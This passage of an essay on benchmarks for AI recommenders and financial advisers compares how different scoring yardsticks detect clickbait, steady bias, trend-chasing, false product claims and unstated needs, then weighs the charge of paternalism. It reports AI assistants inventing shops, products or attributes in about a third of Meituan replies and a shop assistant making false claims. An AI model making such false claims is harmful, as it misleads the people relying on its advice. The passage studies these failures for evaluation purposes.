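| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

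The standard recommender, which ranks places by signals such as popularity and proximity, left almost as many travellers worse off as better off (43.8%). The regret rule closed about 53% of the gap in average utility between that recommender and one with perfect knowledge, and left about a fifth fewer travellers worse off. Uğurel and Yabe report these improvements as two thirds and 30%, but their tables give the lower figures.

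The simulation favours the rules because the recommender estimates travel costs with the same formula that determines the travellers' utility. Real people's enjoyment would be harder to predict, and a poor estimate could lead a system to withhold good suggestions. The option to recommend nothing is still useful in a benchmark, because a test that requires a recommendation every time can't measure whether a system can identify when its suggestions are unlikely to help.

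### Which failures each yardstick can detect

A measure detects a failure if advice with that failure scores lower than similar advice without it. The table also includes Conv-FinRe's inferred utility and the realised payoff that Liang and colleagues used to score purchases in their simulated shop.

| Yardstick | Clickbait | A user's steady bias | Trend-chasing | False product claims | A need the user never stated |
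|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | Only with ratings | No | No | No | If purchases reflect it |
| Stated requirements | If it breaks a requirement | If it breaks a requirement | If it breaks a requirement | If the product breaks a requirement | If the catalogue records it |
| Outside standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | If the model includes it |
| Utility inferred from choices | If the user rarely falls for it | No | Barely | No | If choices reveal it |
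| Realised payoff | Yes | Over many outcomes | Over many outcomes | Yes, if it affects the purchase | If the payoff counts it |

Clickbait leads people to make choices they later regret, so a benchmark based on purchase records rewards it. RecoAtlas partly avoids this problem on Amazon, where a disappointed buyer's two-star rating keeps the product off the reference list, but not on H&M, where every purchase counts. A catalogue check ignores an item's appeal, but a film with a misleading trailer still passes if its length and genre are right. The life-cycle optimum gives an individual share no credit for being exciting. Inferred utility detects clickbait only if the user rarely falls for it, as with Ann's lapses. A realised payoff depends on what the buyer got, so the product's appeal beforehand doesn't count.

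Ben's habit of putting his house deposit into volatile shares is a steady bias. Logged behaviour and inferred utility both depend on his purchases, so neither detects it. If he asked for low volatility, a check against that requirement would catch an adviser who ignored it, but his bias may also affect what he asks for. An outside standard doesn't depend on his choices, so it can detect the bias if it covers his situation. Choukhmane and colleagues' model leaves out housing, so it would need a deposit date to judge his case. A realised payoff could make his shares look like a good choice after one lucky year, and it would take many outcomes to show how the risk harms him.

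Trend-chasing is hard to detect because users often like what is popular. Recommending best-sellers helps an agent recover past purchases, and Conv-FinRe's formula counts a recent price rise as a benefit. In *τ-Rec-Books*, the script that proposes popular books solved every task in which the user would reveal the requirements. Another script recommended the most popular unread book that matched the opening request, and solved only 7% of the tasks in which it should have asked for more. The benchmark can therefore detect trend-chasing that ignores a requirement, but not trend-chasing among books that qualify. Scoring against the life-cycle optimum does not reward favouring assets that rose last year, and the study also detected passive trend-chasing in portfolios that drifted towards assets that had risen. Measuring payoffs would reveal trend-chasing only after the trend ended.

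False product claims are common in at least one real service. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,391 replies from an assistant on the Chinese services platform Meituan. About 33% invented a shop or product or misstated the attributes of a real one, and 12% contained other unfounded claims. A language model labelled most of the replies, following patterns from 2,000 that people had checked.

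Most of these benchmarks don't check whether an assistant's claims about a product are true. RecoAtlas scores product codes, Conv-FinRe scores rankings, and the life-cycle study scores dollar amounts. Checking a recommendation against a catalogue catches a false claim only if the product lacks something the user required, so a film that meets every condition passes even if the assistant invents a prize for it. Scoring the user's realised payoff penalises false claims that lead to a worse purchase, which is how Liang and colleagues exposed their shop assistant's false claims. A harmless false claim doesn't change the payoff, so detecting it requires checking the reply itself, as Zeng and colleagues do.

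*τ-Rec-Books* tests unstated needs most directly, but only those that match a field in its catalogue, such as genre or language. Purchases can also reflect unstated needs. For example, a left-handed guitar on the reference list would reveal a need that the shopper forgot to mention, although the agent would have had no way to know about it. Conv-FinRe infers an unstated tolerance for risk, but not when someone needs the money. The life-cycle model includes the risk of losing a job, so it favours savings that are easy to withdraw. Only 6% of respondents mentioned such savings, but 84% of GPT-5.2's replies did. Liang and colleagues' payoff covers one feature and the price, so a television too wide for the buyer's wall could still get the top score.

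### The charge of paternalism

The outside standard detects a steady bias because it ignores the user's choices, which is also the main objection to it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstruct what people would have wanted if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes a rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. Ben may have no settled attitude to volatility beneath his choices, in which case a score for how well advice fits that attitude measures the researchers' opinion. The objection also applies to Conv-FinRe, whose formula replaces what people chose with what they supposedly should have chosen.

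The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *Liberal AI* (2026) that AI advisers can help people overcome missing information and biases, which harm their future selves, while leaving them free to choose. His earlier article, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), argues that the advice should be highly personalised because people care about different things, and warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit biases.

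Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the right to refuse is not enough. In the liberal tradition that Sunstein draws on, people should choose for themselves because they know their own interests best. That reason no longer holds if an adviser knows better, even if every option remains available. The concern is more pressing when developers use a benchmark's score as a training reward, because one standard could then shape the advice that millions of people receive by default.

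Another reply is that users themselves can supply the standard. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that tries to identify the preferences that temptation hides and imposes no moral constraints beyond them. This answers the complaint about imposing values, but not Infante and colleagues' doubt that such preferences exist. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests learning what people want their preferences to be. Ben could then say that he would rather not be drawn to volatile shares, so nobody would have to infer it.

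The charge of paternalism is strongest when a standard is applied to a matter of taste. A retiree who wants to leave money to grandchildren has a good reason to withdraw less than 4% a year, and it is wrong to count that as a mistake because the model leaves out bequests. The charge is weaker against the finding that the chatbot doesn't rebalance portfolios, because Choukhmane and colleagues still found a gap when they compared its advice with the optimum for the levels of patience and risk aversion that best fit the advice. It is weaker still against the finding that the chatbot told simulated people to halve their spending after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

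A benchmark could answer much of the objection by asking each person for their goals, such as leaving a bequest or buying a house by a certain date, and calculating the optimum for those goals. The standard would then depend on Ben's plan to buy a house next year rather than on his purchases.
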